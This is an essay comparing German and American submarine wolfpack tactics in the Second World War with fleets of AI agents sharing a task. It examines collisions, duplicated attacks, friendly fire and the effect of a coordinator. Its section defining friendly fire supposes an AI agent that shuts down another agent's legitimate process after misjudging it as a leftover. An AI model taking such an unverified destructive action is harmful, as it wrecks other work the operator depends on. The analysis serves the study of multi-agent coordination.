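# Duplicated work and friendly fire among AI agents without a coordinator: what submarine wolfpacks do and do not show

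## How submarine packs and fleets of AI agents are organised

A wolfpack, or pack, is a group of submarines that a navy sends against the same convoy, a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. The German navy made the tactic famous in the Battle of the Atlantic, the campaign of 1939 to 1945 in which its submarines, the U-boats, tried to cut Britain off from imported food, fuel and arms. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, devised the tactic to counter convoys. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) explain in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* that a convoy is little easier to find in an ocean than a single ship, and a lone submarine that finds one cannot sink all of it. Dönitz therefore needed a way to search a wide front for convoys and then bring many boats to attack one.

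The Germans controlled two stages of a submarine pack operation in quite different ways, but a common account doesn't distinguish between them. According to that account, the packs had no central coordinator, and this led to overlapping attacks, collisions and friendly fire, more so as the packs grew. Whether this is true matters to anyone who runs many AI agents on a shared task, since the agents may get in one another's way for the same reason.

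### From patrol line to attack

U-boat Archive's *U-Boat Strategy and Tactics*, a British Admiralty summary, sets out the German procedure step by step but warns that boats rarely followed the textbook forms exactly. It is part of a June 1944 publication that, according to U-boat Archive, drew on interrogations of captured crews.

An operation normally began with a patrol line of up to about 25 boats, spread across the convoy routes about 20 miles apart. Each boat patrolled within roughly 10 miles of the line. Lookouts sighted a convoy at 10 to 15 miles on average, so in clear weather two neighbouring boats could just about cover the gap between them, and a full line could watch a front of nearly 500 miles. Many convoys still slipped around or through the line, as the U.S. Naval Institute noted in a 2008 history of the campaign.

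The boat that first sighted a convoy had to hold its fire and act as contact-keeper. It reported the convoy's position to U-boat Command (*Befehlshaber der Unterseeboote*, or BdU), the headquarters on land, then followed at the edge of visibility and sent a new report about once an hour. In bad visibility it also transmitted a radio signal on which the other boats could take a bearing. Headquarters then ordered particular boats to close in, most of them from the same patrol line, and each one signalled briefly when it gained contact. Their captains took up a formation, usually a semicircle around the convoy's line of approach. Headquarters gave the order to attack when it judged that enough boats had arrived. This kind of command by radio from land is called shore control.

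Once the battle had begun, headquarters stopped directing the boats and each captain chose his own target and position. The Admiralty found "no such thing as co-ordinated action between U-boats" at this stage. Boats seldom radioed one another unless their link to headquarters had failed, so a captain learned about the rest of the pack mostly by listening in on the area's radio frequency. In a typical night attack, he ran in on the surface, past the escorts and into the columns of merchant ships, and fired his four bow torpedoes and, if possible, the two in the stern. He then escaped behind the convoy or dived among the wakes.

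Convoy SC 7, which lost more ships than most convoys, met such an attack in October 1940. One U-boat found the convoy of 34 ships, sank two and retreated from a British flying boat. Dönitz hurriedly assembled a pack, and five U-boats then moved through the convoy at will. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the loss at 22 ships and adds that even the Germans had trouble working out which boat had done what. Evidently, an undirected attack could succeed on a large scale.

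Historians and wartime intelligence officers differ on whether the boats in a pack were meant to attack simultaneously. According to the Admiralty's summary, all boats aimed to strike at the same moment to cause the most confusion, but seldom managed it. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, describes direct orders to attack individually and not simultaneously. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because boats could start on a common signal and still attack separately. In neither account did anyone assign target ships to individual boats.

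### A coordinator for the assembly only

Headquarters therefore coordinated the German pack's assembly but not its attack, so "no central coordinator" is accurate only for the attack. According to Lloyd, captains had to radio home their position, the weather, any sighting, that they were about to attack, the result, and the state of the boat afterwards. Headquarters used these reports to decide where to move boats. An entry in its war diary from the beginning of May 1943, which U-boat Archive reproduces in translation, records 31 boats stalking one convoy. On the same day, headquarters ordered two other groups to steer east and form a patrol strip by the next morning, so that a convoy it expected could not pass in the night.

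Headquarters on shore kept some control even when boats were near the enemy. In another entry, which U-boat Archive also reproduces, headquarters gave the boats a sector in which to search for a lost convoy. One boat then reported a group of ships. Reports from two others identified it as a patrol group, and headquarters ordered the boats to leave it alone. That order rested on a comparison of reports that no single captain could have made. Headquarters decided which group of ships to attack, but never which boat should attack which ship within it.

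Dönitz considered putting an officer at sea in charge. Lloyd and colleagues report that he rejected the idea because such a commander would either stay too far from the convoy to learn anything useful or come so close that he had to look after his own boat. The handbook for U-boat commanders allowed one exception, which was that Dönitz could appoint a local commander to find a convoy again after the pack had lost it. The U.S. Naval Institute likewise considers coordination during the attack too impractical. Lloyd and colleagues are less convinced. They accept that complex operations might have needed control from shore, but argue that a simple attack would have required very little local command, and they suspect that Dönitz enjoyed running things himself. Control from shore was also limited by radio delays. The May 1943 entry records that reports from the boats arrived late because of interference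 near the convoy. With late reports, headquarters could still send boats to an area but could hardly keep two of them apart in the dark.

In the Pacific, the United States Navy trained three or four boats together and sent them to sea under a tactical commander who sailed with them (Hoffman, 2016, *The American Wolf Packs*). German packs were ad hoc, often much larger, and had no commander sailing with them.

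### AI agents and how one operator comes to run many

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. As *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains, software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and returns the result to the model as new input. A common design repeats a cycle of planning, acting and observing until the task is done. For instance, a coding agent reads an error message, edits a file, runs the tests and reads the next message.

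An agent can take into account only the text it currently holds and what it looks up. Running on the same model does not give two agents a shared memory, just as two U-boats of the same type did not share a lookout. An agent has no information about what another is doing unless it receives a message or finds a trace of the other's work in a shared file.

A fleet is several AI agents working at the same time for one operator, such as a programmer or a company. Some fleets are started to save time. For example, a programmer with forty bugs to fix might start ten agents because one would take all day. Other fleets grow with little planning. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose departments each automate their own work and then find that their processes interact. An agent that handles new employees has to work with one that grants them computer access and another that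 sets up their pay.

The agents in a fleet usually share resources as well as a purpose, and this sharing can cause their work to conflict. They may read and change the same files and take tasks from the same list. They often act through the same accounts, so an outside service or another agent may be unable to tell from the account name which of them took an action. They also compete for computing resources, such as processor time and memory, and for any budget the operator has set.

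Operators arrange their fleets in several ways. In the simplest, the agents are independent. Each works alone, and they share only what they leave in common files. The departmental agents of Reid and colleagues come close to this, since each has its own standing task and contacts the others only occasionally.

Agents can also coordinate as equals, with none in charge. They exchange messages frequently and decide together how to divide a common goal and combine the results. Reid and colleagues warn that discussion in such a group can produce errors as well as correct them.

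In the third arrangement, an agent or program called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and collects the results. Messages run between the orchestrator and each worker. The orchestrator can keep track of the whole task, but the workers generally cannot see it, so a bad division of the task harms all the work that follows, as Reid and colleagues point out.

U-boat Command, which directed the German packs from shore, did less than an orchestrator does. It decided which boats went to which convoy but did not assign each boat a ship to attack. An orchestrator divides the work among its agents before they start. It may then wait for the results, or keep watching and reassign work as the situation changes. The nearest counterpart to a German pack is a fleet whose operator gives many agents the same problem and lets each choose what to do on it.

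### Duplicated effort, interference and friendly fire

Overlapping attacks, collisions and friendly fire are different failures, though the common account mentions them together. It helps to define each one in a way that fits both submarines and software.

Duplicated effort means that two or more units work on a target or task that needed only one. For example, a second captain torpedoes a ship that the first had already doomed, or two agents repair the same fault. Repeated work counts as duplicated only if one unit would have been enough. In their simulation of a convoy battle, Lloyd and colleagues assume that a ship carrying lumber or oil might take as many as four torpedoes to sink immediately, so a second boat's attack on it would not have been wasted. Operators also sometimes give several agents the same question on purpose and let them vote on the answer, which can correct individual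 mistakes.

Interference occurs when one unit's action spoils what another has done or is doing. The collisions between U-boats in 1942 and 1943 are examples, as would be a premature attack that alerts the escorts while the other boats are still getting into position. Similarly, an AI agent may save its own version of a file over changes that another has just made. Interference can happen without either unit misidentifying the other, if they act in the same place at the wrong time.

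Friendly fire, in a narrower sense than everyday usage, is a deliberate action against a unit on one's own side, or against its work, because the attacker misread its owner or purpose. A captain commits friendly fire if he torpedoes another U-boat because he believes it is an escort, but not if he rams one by accident. An AI agent would do the equivalent if it found an unfamiliar process running on a shared computer, classified it as a leftover and shut it down, when a second agent had started it for good reason. "Deliberate" here means only that the action was aimed at that process, and implies nothing about the agent's inner life.

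A fleet of agents with one operator has a shared goal, as the U-boats did. When such a group duplicates work or suffers friendly fire, the cause is usually miscoordination rather than a conflict of interest. Each unit does something that makes sense from its own point of view, but the actions fit together badly. Reid and colleagues stress that this can happen even when all the agents have compatible aims and a single organisation oversees them. They also describe an exception. If the operator gives agents separate objectives and a limited supply of something they all need, each can pursue its own objective in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. The U-boat service had this problem to a small degree, because a captain's fame depended on his personal score, and some captains fired several torpedoes at one ship to make sure they got the credit. Better information about what the others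 are doing would not fix this, because the problem comes from what the operator or the navy rewards.

For units that share a goal, the testable claim is that a lack of direction during the work causes duplicated effort, interference and friendly fire, and that adding direction removes them. A list of collisions in German packs is not enough to support this, because boats running without lights at night might collide under a commander as well. A test has to compare groups that had direction during the work with groups that did not, keeping the number of units and the means of communication the same as far as possible.

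## Collisions and wasted attacks in German packs

Comparing packs with and without direction is worthwhile only if the failures actually happened. For the German packs, the evidence is much stronger for some failures than for others. Two collisions are beyond doubt, because men from the boats involved described them. Boats also attacked ships that other boats had already hit, although this was often useful. Evidence that boats fired on one another is much harder to find.

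### The ramming of U-254

The first of the two collisions happened in December 1942, during an operation against convoy HX 217, which was sailing from New York to Liverpool. According to Action Stations, a naval history newsletter, 33 merchant ships set out, eleven turned back and eight more joined off Halifax, leaving about 30. Two destroyers and four corvettes escorted them.

U-boat Command's war diary (*F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, U-boat Archive) records the pack's growth day by day. Seven boats, called group Panzer, lay in wait on the western part of the route. On 4 December one of them, U-524, overheard English voice radio from about ten stations, and Command moved the group across the convoy's expected path. U-524 found the convoy at noon on 6 December. Two boats from a refuelling point joined Panzer. At dusk on the 7th Command sent in the nine boats of a second group, Draufgänger, which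 had been waiting further east for a convoy going the other way. Another four boats arrived on the 9th. In all, 22 boats operated against the convoy, though never all at once.

On the night of 8 December, U-221 of the Draufgänger group was chasing the convoy at high speed on the surface. It was very dark, with a rain squall and waves of two and a half to four metres. According to the log of its captain, Hans Trojer, the lookouts saw another U-boat coming at full speed from starboard at 21:34. Trojer turned as hard as he could but struck the rear of its hull. The other boat was U-254 of the Panzer group, which was also chasing the convoy, on a crossing course. Trojer saw about thirty men in life jackets in the water. His crew turned on searchlights and threw lines, and some jumped in on ropes, but in two hours they saved only four men, and forty-one died. The collision took two boats out of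 the pack, because U-221 could no longer dive and had to go home.

Action Stations dates the collision to 7 December, but Command's diary puts it at 22:25 on the 8th. The diary must be right about the day, because U-254 reported a torpedo miss at 23:00 on the 7th. The post-war service record *Patrols by U-254* also dates the boat's loss to 8 December.

### Why Command refused to set limits

Command wrote in its diary the same day that this was the first ramming between two U-boats during a convoy operation. Rammings had happened outside convoy operations, and Command's list of losses for November includes U-272, rammed and sunk while training in the Baltic. Given the darkness and rough sea, Command did not blame Trojer. It added that such damage had long been possible with so many boats present, and judged that using more than 13 to 15 boats against one convoy was generally not practicable.

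It then refused to limit how many boats attacked, when they attacked or what positions they took up, even to prevent collisions. Captains were to keep to the maxim "on to the target as quickly as possible, attack as often as possible".

Command's judgment about 13 to 15 boats is in tension with its refusal to limit their number. It may have meant the figure as a rough guide to how many boats to send, and the refusal as a promise not to hold back any that were already there. In practice the figure had little effect. The four extra boats joined the next day, and the operation continued with 19. Before the end of the month, Command had 22 boats in position against another convoy, ON 154. ibiblio's *The Opening of the Convoy Battle*, an American intelligence history based on intercepted U-boat messages, reports that 14 of 45 ships were sunk and that the U-boats were "relatively unscathed", so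 Command is unlikely to have concluded that it had sent too many.

The refusal involved a trade-off, because a limit prevents collisions by making some boats hold back. If Command had assigned each boat an hour for attacking or a side of the convoy, a captain who found a gap in the escort at the wrong hour or on the wrong side would have had to let it go, and he could not count on finding another. Visibility around HX 217 fell to 500 metres at times, and boats kept losing the convoy and finding it again. Usually only five or six of the 22 were in contact. With a limit of 14 boats, the same share would have been three or four.

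Command weighed these lost chances against a danger that was small by its standards. It had lost 15 boats to all causes in November and thought aircraft had probably sunk most of them. In more than three years of war, it had counted one ramming during a convoy operation. It also measured success in tonnage. On the day of the collision, Dönitz was in Berlin, telling the naval high command again that sinking merchant tonnage was the U-boats' main task. An extra attack might sink a ship of 5,000 tons or more, so Command would have thought a rule that prevented even a few attacks did more harm than good.

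The weak point in this reasoning was the value of an attack, which command had to estimate from captains' reports. For HX 217, those reports turned out to be far too optimistic. Commanders who overestimate how often attacks succeed will also overestimate how many successful attacks a safety rule prevents.

The diary also gives some reason to doubt that the boats collided because they lacked a coordinator. Headquarters, which had the authority to set rules for the attack, foresaw collisions and accepted them so that the boats could attack more often. An officer coordinating the boats at sea with the same priorities might well have done the same.

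### How the number of pairs grows

Command's sense that large packs were dangerous has a simple basis in arithmetic. A collision takes two boats, so the risk depends on the number of pairs. Each of n boats can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Boats | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | a typical American pack |
| 8 | 28 | the patrol line of U-439 and U-659, May 1943 |
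| 15 | 105 | the upper end of Command's "13 to 15" |
| 22 | 231 | the boats sent against HX 217 |
| 34 | 561 | group Panther, October 1942, the largest pack according to Action Stations |

When a pack grows from 15 boats to 22, its size increases by less than half, but the number of pairs of boats more than doubles. The increase is smaller for each captain, who has 21 other boats to avoid instead of 14.

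The pair count is the maximum number of different pairs that could collide, not an estimate of how many will. Two boats collide only if they reach the same place at the same moment, and most pairs in a large pack never come close to that. Five or six boats in contact with a convoy make only 10 or 15 pairs. Boats hurrying to regain contact nearby add some more, but the total is still likely to be well below 231.

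The expected number of collisions is the number of pairs of boats multiplied by the chance that any given pair collides. That chance depends on the darkness, the sea, the boats' speed, the quality of their lookouts and how much water they share. If it stayed the same regardless of pack size, collisions would increase roughly with the square of the number of boats. But a larger pack may also spread over a larger area, which would lower the chance for each pair.

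### Two boats from a small group

The loss of U-439 and U-659 on 4 May 1943 is the usual example of the danger in large packs, which is odd because the two boats belonged to a small group. On 29 April headquarters had ordered eight boats to form a patrol line called Drossel, according to a radio message in U-boat Archive's *U-230*, though survivors remembered nine. Either number is well below the 13 to 15 that Command had thought practicable.

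British interrogators questioned men from U-439 and U-659. The Naval Intelligence Division's *"U 301," "U 439" and "U 659"* (1943) records their accounts, with a warning that prisoners' statements could not always be verified. On 3 May a German aircraft reported a convoy heading south off Cape Finisterre, in north-western Spain, and survivors said the whole group received orders to attack it. The convoy had 15 small naval craft and three escorting trawlers. Headquarters then reported a second southbound convoy of about 27 ships, and each captain chose for himself which to pursue. Tippelskirch, in U-439, decided to attack the first and leave the second for later. Stock, in U-659, preferred the second. He realised that the two convoys would be in much the same position and that he might easily run into one while looking for the other.

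In the early hours of 4 May, U-439 was running on the surface at about seven knots ahead of the first convoy, while U-659 was heading south at full speed. The weather was fairly rough. U-439's commander, Tippelskirch, apparently turned slightly to port and struck U-659 amidships on the starboard side. He asked U-659's crew by lamp to take off his men. As far as U-439's crew knew, the other crew agreed at first, then replied that their boat was sinking too. British craft later picked up nine of U-439's 48 men and three men from U-659.

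Some survivors blamed U-439's first lieutenant, who was responsible for watching the sector in which U-659 appeared. Star shells behind the boat had drawn his attention away. They also thought Tippelskirch had taken too little care over the watch that night, which included a man who had never stood watch in that boat.

A coordinator might not have saved the two boats by assigning targets. Headquarters could have sent half the line to each convoy, but Tippelskirch and Stock were already after different convoys when they met. To keep them apart, someone would have had to assign each boat its own strip of water, and the captains would have needed to know their positions accurately enough to stay in it. Neither crew's survivors described any contact between the boats before the impact. If each captain had announced his target, the other might have been on his guard, but he still would not have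 known where to look in the dark.

The two collisions also illustrate how little the pair count predicts, and they do not show that risk rises with size. One happened in a pack with 231 pairs, the other in a group with 28, or 36 if there were nine boats. A pair in the smaller group would therefore seem six to eight times as likely to collide, but that comparison is worthless because both groups are known examples only because a collision occurred.

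### Why collisions stayed rare

Action Stations argues that accidents within packs were rare because Atlantic convoys were large and spread out. These convoys often had more than forty ships in parallel columns, which let many boats attack from different directions without getting in one another's way. Convoys in the Pacific and the Mediterranean usually had at most a dozen transports, so a large pack would have been crowded there.

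This is plausible, and the May collision fits it, since the first convoy was small. But both collisions happened while boats were still manoeuvring to attack, when the width of the convoy may matter less than the number of boats using the same approach. The boats around HX 217 were also seldom crowded. Five or six boats in contact could avoid one another most of the time, whatever the size of the convoy.

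ON 154 is a better test because far more boats found it. Command's diary for 28 December, which U-boat Archive also reproduces, describes ten boats holding contact until dark and three more coming up during the night. Thirteen boats make 78 pairs that could have collided, yet neither that entry nor ibiblio's history mentions a collision. The convoy was large, as the argument requires, but the haze had also cleared that afternoon and visibility had become very good, unlike on the night of either collision. One operation cannot separate the effect of a wide convoy from that of clear air. Separating them would take a count of the boats near each convoy on each night, in good and bad weather, with near misses included. Many near misses must have gone unreported because the captains did not see the other boat.

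### Few attacks on the same ship

The operation against HX 217 was wasteful. Command's final summary credited the 22 boats with sinking six ships totalling 36,600 tons and torpedoing another three ships and a destroyer, and Command was disappointed even with that. The true result was worse, since *Action Stations* puts the convoy's losses at two merchant ships. One was the 8,194-ton tanker *Empire Spenser*. The post-war list *Ships hit by U-524* gives it as the only ship that boat sank from the convoy, but Command had credited U-524 with two.

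Duplicated effort explains little of this waste. Three boats, U-524, U-553 and U-758, made all the sinkings that Command recorded during the operation. The rest of the pack mostly did not fire at the same ships, and many boats never got a chance to fire at the convoy. U-boat Archive's *U-615 2nd War Patrol* lists no attack on the convoy during the boat's 46-day patrol, and Command's diary mentions only a triple miss on a lone ship on 4 December. U-boat Archive's *U-604* lists only one attack, on 2 December. Both dates fall before the operation began. The problem was keeping contact with the convoy. According to ibiblio's history, one boat after another found it, but none could stay with it long enough to bring in the rest. Aircraft repeatedly forced boats to dive, and the escorts drove off many others.

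Command could not know beforehand which quarter of the pack would find the convoy in bad visibility, so it had reason to send more boats than it expected to attack. A boat without a target was therefore not necessarily superfluous. The extra boats would have duplicated work only if they had attacked ships that others were already dealing with.

Captains claimed six sinkings from HX 217, but only two ships sank. The captains were probably not claiming the same ships, because their attacks were too far apart in time. U-524 reported its sinkings for 8 December, U-553 for the morning of the 9th, and U-758 for the evening of the 9th and the morning of the 10th. More likely, they heard an explosion in the dark and took it for a hit, or saw a hit and took it for a sinking.

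In some documented cases, however, two boats attacked the same ship. World War Two Daily's *October 18, 1940* (2016) recounts that when the pack attacked convoy SC 7 in October 1940, U-99 damaged the British freighter *Clintonia* and U-123 later sank it with gunfire. On another occasion, the same two boats hit different ships at the same time, though their captains had not agreed on targets. U-boat Archive's *U-99* lists that boat's hit on the Greek ship *Thalia*, and its *U-123* lists the other boat's hit on the British *Sedgepool*, both at 01:55 on 19 October. The logged positions are about 16 nautical miles apart, but U-boat navigation was too rough for that figure to mean much.

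The clearest overlaps come from ON 154. In the entry for 28 December, Command credited U-591, U-628 and U-123 with sinking one damaged ship each. It also listed a ship of 9,419 tons that one boat had torpedoed and another later sank with gunfire. All three damaged ships are listed at 5,000 tons, so some of the captains may have claimed the same one. Command afterwards compared the times and map squares of the reported sinkings, allowed for ships that more than one boat had hit, and arrived at 15 merchant ships sunk, close to the 14 in ibiblio's history.

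Most of these second attacks were probably worth making, because a damaged ship might still reach port and a captain could not easily tell at night whether it would sink anyway. Two captains claiming the same sinking does not prove that a torpedo was wasted, since both attacks may have been needed. Lists of ships sunk do not record how many torpedoes were fired into ships that were already doomed, so the amount of duplication is unknown.

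Command could not have directed the boats at HX 217 to separate ships even if it had wanted to, because it had no clear picture of the battle. On 8 December it blamed the shortage of reports on bad radio conditions. The next day it wrote that either the group, by then 20 boats, had bad reporting discipline or the signals were not getting through, and it decided to send the boats a warning. Some of them later reported that they had no radio contact between 23:00 and 06:00 on two successive nights. Boats usually attacked at night, so Command was cut off from these boats when there was most to coordinate.

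The reports that did arrive were hard to reconcile. U-524 counted ten merchant ships and ten destroyers, while U-553 reported forty ships, widely spaced. U-615 reported that two groups of ships had passed over it two hours apart. Command concluded that the convoy was in two parts, but the boats' reports of their own positions were so unreliable that it could not work out where each part was. To match boats to ships, it would have needed to know where both were.

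### No confirmed case of friendly fire

The diary entries, logs and interrogations from these operations contain no confirmed case in which one boat of a pack fired on another. U-439 and U-659, the usual example, sank in an accidental collision. U-439's crew heard gunfire that night, but the British attributed it to a U-boat's attack on one of their motor gunboats. Shortly before midnight, the U-boat had fired two bursts and set the gunboat's petrol alight.

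Mistaken identity was a real danger, and Command took it seriously. On 7 December 1942 it warned boats to be especially careful when meeting one another, because it expected the British to send out U-570, a captured German submarine. The next day's entry includes a report from the homebound U-224. It had sighted a silhouette that did not answer its request for a recognition signal, and took it for a slow type of German submarine. A radio bearing placed a British vessel, probably a submarine, in another part of the same large map square that evening, so U-224 may have taken an enemy for a friend. Command's warning would have made captains more likely to take a friend for an enemy.

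The new "curly" torpedo brought another risk. It ran straight at first and then turned from side to side, which gave it more chances of hitting a ship in a convoy. Prisoners from U-439 said that before firing one, a boat had to warn every other boat in the neighbourhood and tell them the torpedo's pattern of turns so that they could get clear. Hitting another U-boat this way would have been interference, since nobody had aimed at it. Only months earlier, Command had refused to limit attacks to prevent collisions, but the U-boat service accepted this rule for the attack itself, perhaps more easily because a captain could still fire once he had given the warning.

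The surviving evidence doesn't support the claim that boats in German packs "fired on one another", though it can't quite rule it out. Some boats vanished without explanation, such as U-98, for which Command had "no information" when it listed the losses of November 1942. If another U-boat had torpedoed one of them, there might have been no survivors to report it. But the captain who fired would have believed he had sunk an enemy submarine and had every reason to claim it, so Command could have compared his report with the missing boat's last known position.

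## What changed when a commander sailed with the pack

No commander sailed with the packs whose boats collided in 1942 and 1943. The German navy had tried sending one in the first weeks of the war but soon stopped. The American navy made it standard practice from 1943.

### Hartmann's pack of October 1939

At the beginning of October 1939 Dönitz had only a handful of boats for the Atlantic, so he planned to send them against the Gibraltar convoys as a group rather than scatter them. Werner Hartmann, who led a flotilla and had just taken command of U-37, was to be the senior officer and take control in convoy operations "if necessary", according to the war diary in U-boat Archive. The group's six boats came from two flotillas that had never exercised together, according to *German submarine U-37 (1938)*, an encyclopedia article. Half of them were lost before the group met a convoy. U-40 struck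 a mine in the English Channel, and destroyers sank U-42 and U-45 west of Ireland, according to Sagerholm's *The Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*.

On 17 October U-46 reported a convoy from Gibraltar, HG 3. Hartmann's diary, translated in U-boat Archive's *U-37* (2024), records his movements almost hour by hour. He sighted the convoy at 15:30, dived, and an hour later was in the middle of it because the ships had turned. He torpedoed the 10,183-ton *Yorkshire*, went deep to avoid being rammed, and endured 40 to 50 depth charges. Nearly three hours passed before he was back on the surface. His first recorded order to another boat after the sighting came at 19:35, when he met U-46 and told its captain by megaphone to chase a tanker.

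At 21:00 Hartmann radioed five boats to form a patrol line by the next morning. Two of them, U-42 and U-45, had probably been lost days earlier. During the night U-48 found the convoy again, and Hartmann redirected all the boats to its position. His own boat came up in the wrong place because its navigation was off by 28 nautical miles. Destroyers and aircraft then kept it submerged for most of the next five hours, and he called off the pursuit.

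Hartmann regrouped his boats overnight, the kind of work headquarters later did from shore. He could not direct them when the convoy was in front of him, because he was also the captain of one of the attacking boats. In his proposals on leadership at the end of the diary, he wanted every boat to be able to send and receive on every frequency in use. He also wanted headquarters to keep the commander at sea informed of which boats were missing, but he did not propose moving command ashore.

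Command's first verdict was favourable. Its report of 23 October, also in U-boat Archive, credited the three remaining boats with three named ships and an unidentified tanker, called the controlled operation "promising", and blamed torpedo failures for limiting the number of sinkings. Someone has tallied eleven such failures by hand on a second copy in U-boat Archive. With so many failures, the number of ships sunk is a poor measure of how well Hartmann led. The next part of the war diary in U-boat Archive shows that in early November Dönitz was still holding boats in port so that he could try again with a full group.

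Sagerholm, a retired American submarine admiral, judges the operation more harshly. He thinks it confirmed that nobody could control the pack tactically from one of the boats, since the commander had to stay on the surface and therefore at a distance. Hartmann had the opposite trouble, because he went in close, dived and lost touch. Dönitz later objected that a commander at sea would be either too far away or too busy with his own boat, which covers both cases. A second attempt in November went much the same way, and Dönitz let his boats hunt alone until he had more of them. When he returned to packs about eight months later, he controlled them from shore.

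That did not fix the problem Hartmann had been unable to solve. The times in Command's report show that U-46's signals of 17 October took between 45 minutes and more than four hours to arrive. With information that old, headquarters could assemble a pack but not direct its attack.

### Momsen's three boats

Before the war, American submariners tried simultaneous attacks by several boats, but the boats could not communicate well enough to keep clear of one another. Hoffman reports that the navy reconsidered the idea in late 1941 but dropped it for fear of friendly fire. By 1943 its submarines had radar and voice radio, and Admiral Ernest King, the fleet's commander, told the Pacific force to train a group for coordinated action.

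Captains Charles Momsen and John Brown worked out pack tactics on a dance floor at Pearl Harbor, according to a 2009 HistoryNet article. The floor was a checkerboard 80 feet square, with each square representing 1,000 yards. Submarine captains sat behind bamboo screens with telephones and got three-second looks at a model convoy, roughly what they would have seen through a periscope. After trials with packs of two to eight boats, Momsen and Brown settled on three because Japanese convoys rarely had more than ten ships.

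The three boats were to attack in turn. Whichever found the convoy first reported its position to the other two and then attacked. Afterwards it became the "trailer", which reloaded, picked off stragglers and kept the others informed of the convoy's course and speed. The other two, the "flankers", attacked alternately from either side. Momsen drilled the captains in this and wrote a simple code for their short-range radio, so they could talk without the Japanese listening in. An on-scene commander sailed in one of the boats but was not its captain, so he did not have to command both a boat and the pack, as Hartmann had.

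Taking turns also limits interference. If only one boat at a time fires into the convoy and each flanker has its own side, a captain has some idea where the other two are. After U-221 rammed U-254, German Command refused to impose this sort of limit.

### The verdict of the first patrols

In a trial on 29 August 1943, three submarines made five successful mock attacks on an American convoy in one night, though coordinating them proved difficult. The first pack, *Cero*, *Shad* and *Grayback*, left Midway on 1 October with Momsen in command aboard *Cero*. On 10 October *Grayback*'s captain sighted smoke where intelligence had told the pack to expect a convoy, and he attacked at once without telling the others. One of his four torpedoes hit. He then spent much of the next 24 hours trying and failing to reach the other boats by radio. The following night *Cero* found the enemy by radar but could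 not reach the other boats either. HistoryNet attributes the failures to radios that were unsuited to short distances, and adds that a submerged boat could receive nothing.

The navy nevertheless credited the pack with sinking five ships and damaging eight. Hoffman writes that many of its captains still said they would rather hunt alone, and that they believed the communication problems had no technical solution and friendly fire was unavoidable. Momsen himself recommended moving command from the officer at sea to Pearl Harbor. Charles Lockwood, the admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, overruled him immediately.

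The captains' fear of hitting one another deserves some weight, because they had it despite having a commander with them, a code, months of preparation and only two other boats to worry about. Their preference for hunting alone is weaker evidence, since a captain who hunted alone also kept the rewards for himself.

Fear of firing on a friendly boat shaped the tactics that followed, and in practice the packs put "cooperative search" ahead of attacking together. In May and June 1944, for example, Captain Leon Blair spread his pack's three boats in a line 15 miles apart, and over one week they met four convoys. When the fourth appeared, he assigned *Shark* and *Pilotfish* to it and kept *Pintado* on the third. When *Pintado* could not catch up, he sent it to join the others. The boats also told one another their positions to avoid mistaking a packmate for an enemy. Hartmann had similarly sent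 U-46 after a tanker, but the later German packs had no officer at sea to give such orders.

By Blair's own count, the pack made 23 approaches that week, two of them simultaneous and three very closely coordinated. He claimed 30 hits from 30 torpedoes, all fired by two of the boats, while *Pilotfish* fired none.

Other packs do not show that better coordination brought more sinkings. The third pack, in late 1943, worked together better than the first two but sank only one small freighter and fired only 18 of its 72 torpedoes. A pack in the spring of 1944 sank seven ships while coordinating poorly. With so few patrols, the number of convoys that happened to cross a pack's area could easily have affected its sinkings more than anything its commander did.

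### Surprise, and the *Parche*

Hoffman notes that historians have criticised attacking in turn because it gave up surprise and made the escorts' work simpler. The first torpedo alerts every escort, and if the boats keep to their turns, the escorts have only one boat to deal with at a time.

However, escorts that were busy attacking one boat could leave an opening for another. A submarine that attacked alone drew all the escorts, which drove it deep and away from the ships it had damaged. On 2 June 1944 an escort spent half an hour dropping 48 depth charges on *Pintado*, which helped *Shark* close on a large transport. Late that evening *Shark* hit two ships with four torpedoes.

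The most celebrated American pack attack did not follow the drill. On the evening of 30 July 1944 *Hammerhead*, one of a pack of three, found a convoy of 17 merchant ships and six escorts. Captain Lew Parks, the on-scene commander aboard *Parche*, ordered its captain, Lawson Ramage, to give chase, though they were unlikely to catch the convoy. Eight hours later Ramage surfaced inside it in the dark. In 34 minutes he fired 19 torpedoes, from as close as 500 yards, and at least 14 hit. He passed within 50 feet of a Japanese corvette, which could not lower its guns far enough to fire at him. Lockwood credited *Parche* with four ships and *Steelhead*, the third boat, with two.

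Hoffman compares Ramage's attack with the way a classic U-boat commander fought, and calls it loosely coordinated and dependent on individual initiative. Parks's contribution was the decision to pursue. One action cannot settle whether loose coordination works better than a set order of attack, especially when that action is famous because it succeeded. Ramage received the Medal of Honor for it, and a captain who tried the same thing and achieved nothing would be much harder to find in the histories.

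### A simulated salvo

British naval staff worried that the Germans would think of having every U-boat fire at once instead of attacking in turn. In September 1940 they worked out what would happen if U-boats stood about 8,000 yards from the centre of a convoy and fired into the mass of ships without picking a target. Lloyd and colleagues tested the idea with a computer simulation of two battles, over convoy SC 107 in November 1942 and the small tanker convoy TM 1 in January 1943.

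Lloyd and colleagues first entered the recorded attacks on SC 107 and adjusted the model until it reproduced the real outcome. Then they replaced those attacks with a salvo from 16 boats in two lines of eight, one on each side of the convoy. Each boat fired four torpedoes at the convoy's centre, all 64 within about a minute. Every torpedo's track had a random error, with a typical standard deviation of 2,000 yards at a range of 10,000 yards. A ship needed up to four hits to sink, and until it sank, it shielded the ships behind it. They ran the salvo 100 times and found that it did best when fired from almost directly abeam.

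| SC 107 | Actual attacks | Simulated salvo |
|---|---|---|
| Boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32 | 64 |
| Ships sunk | 15, over four days | 29, in one attack |
| Ships sunk per boat | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Torpedoes fired per boat | 2.3 | 4 |
| Ships sunk per torpedo | 0.47 | 0.45 |

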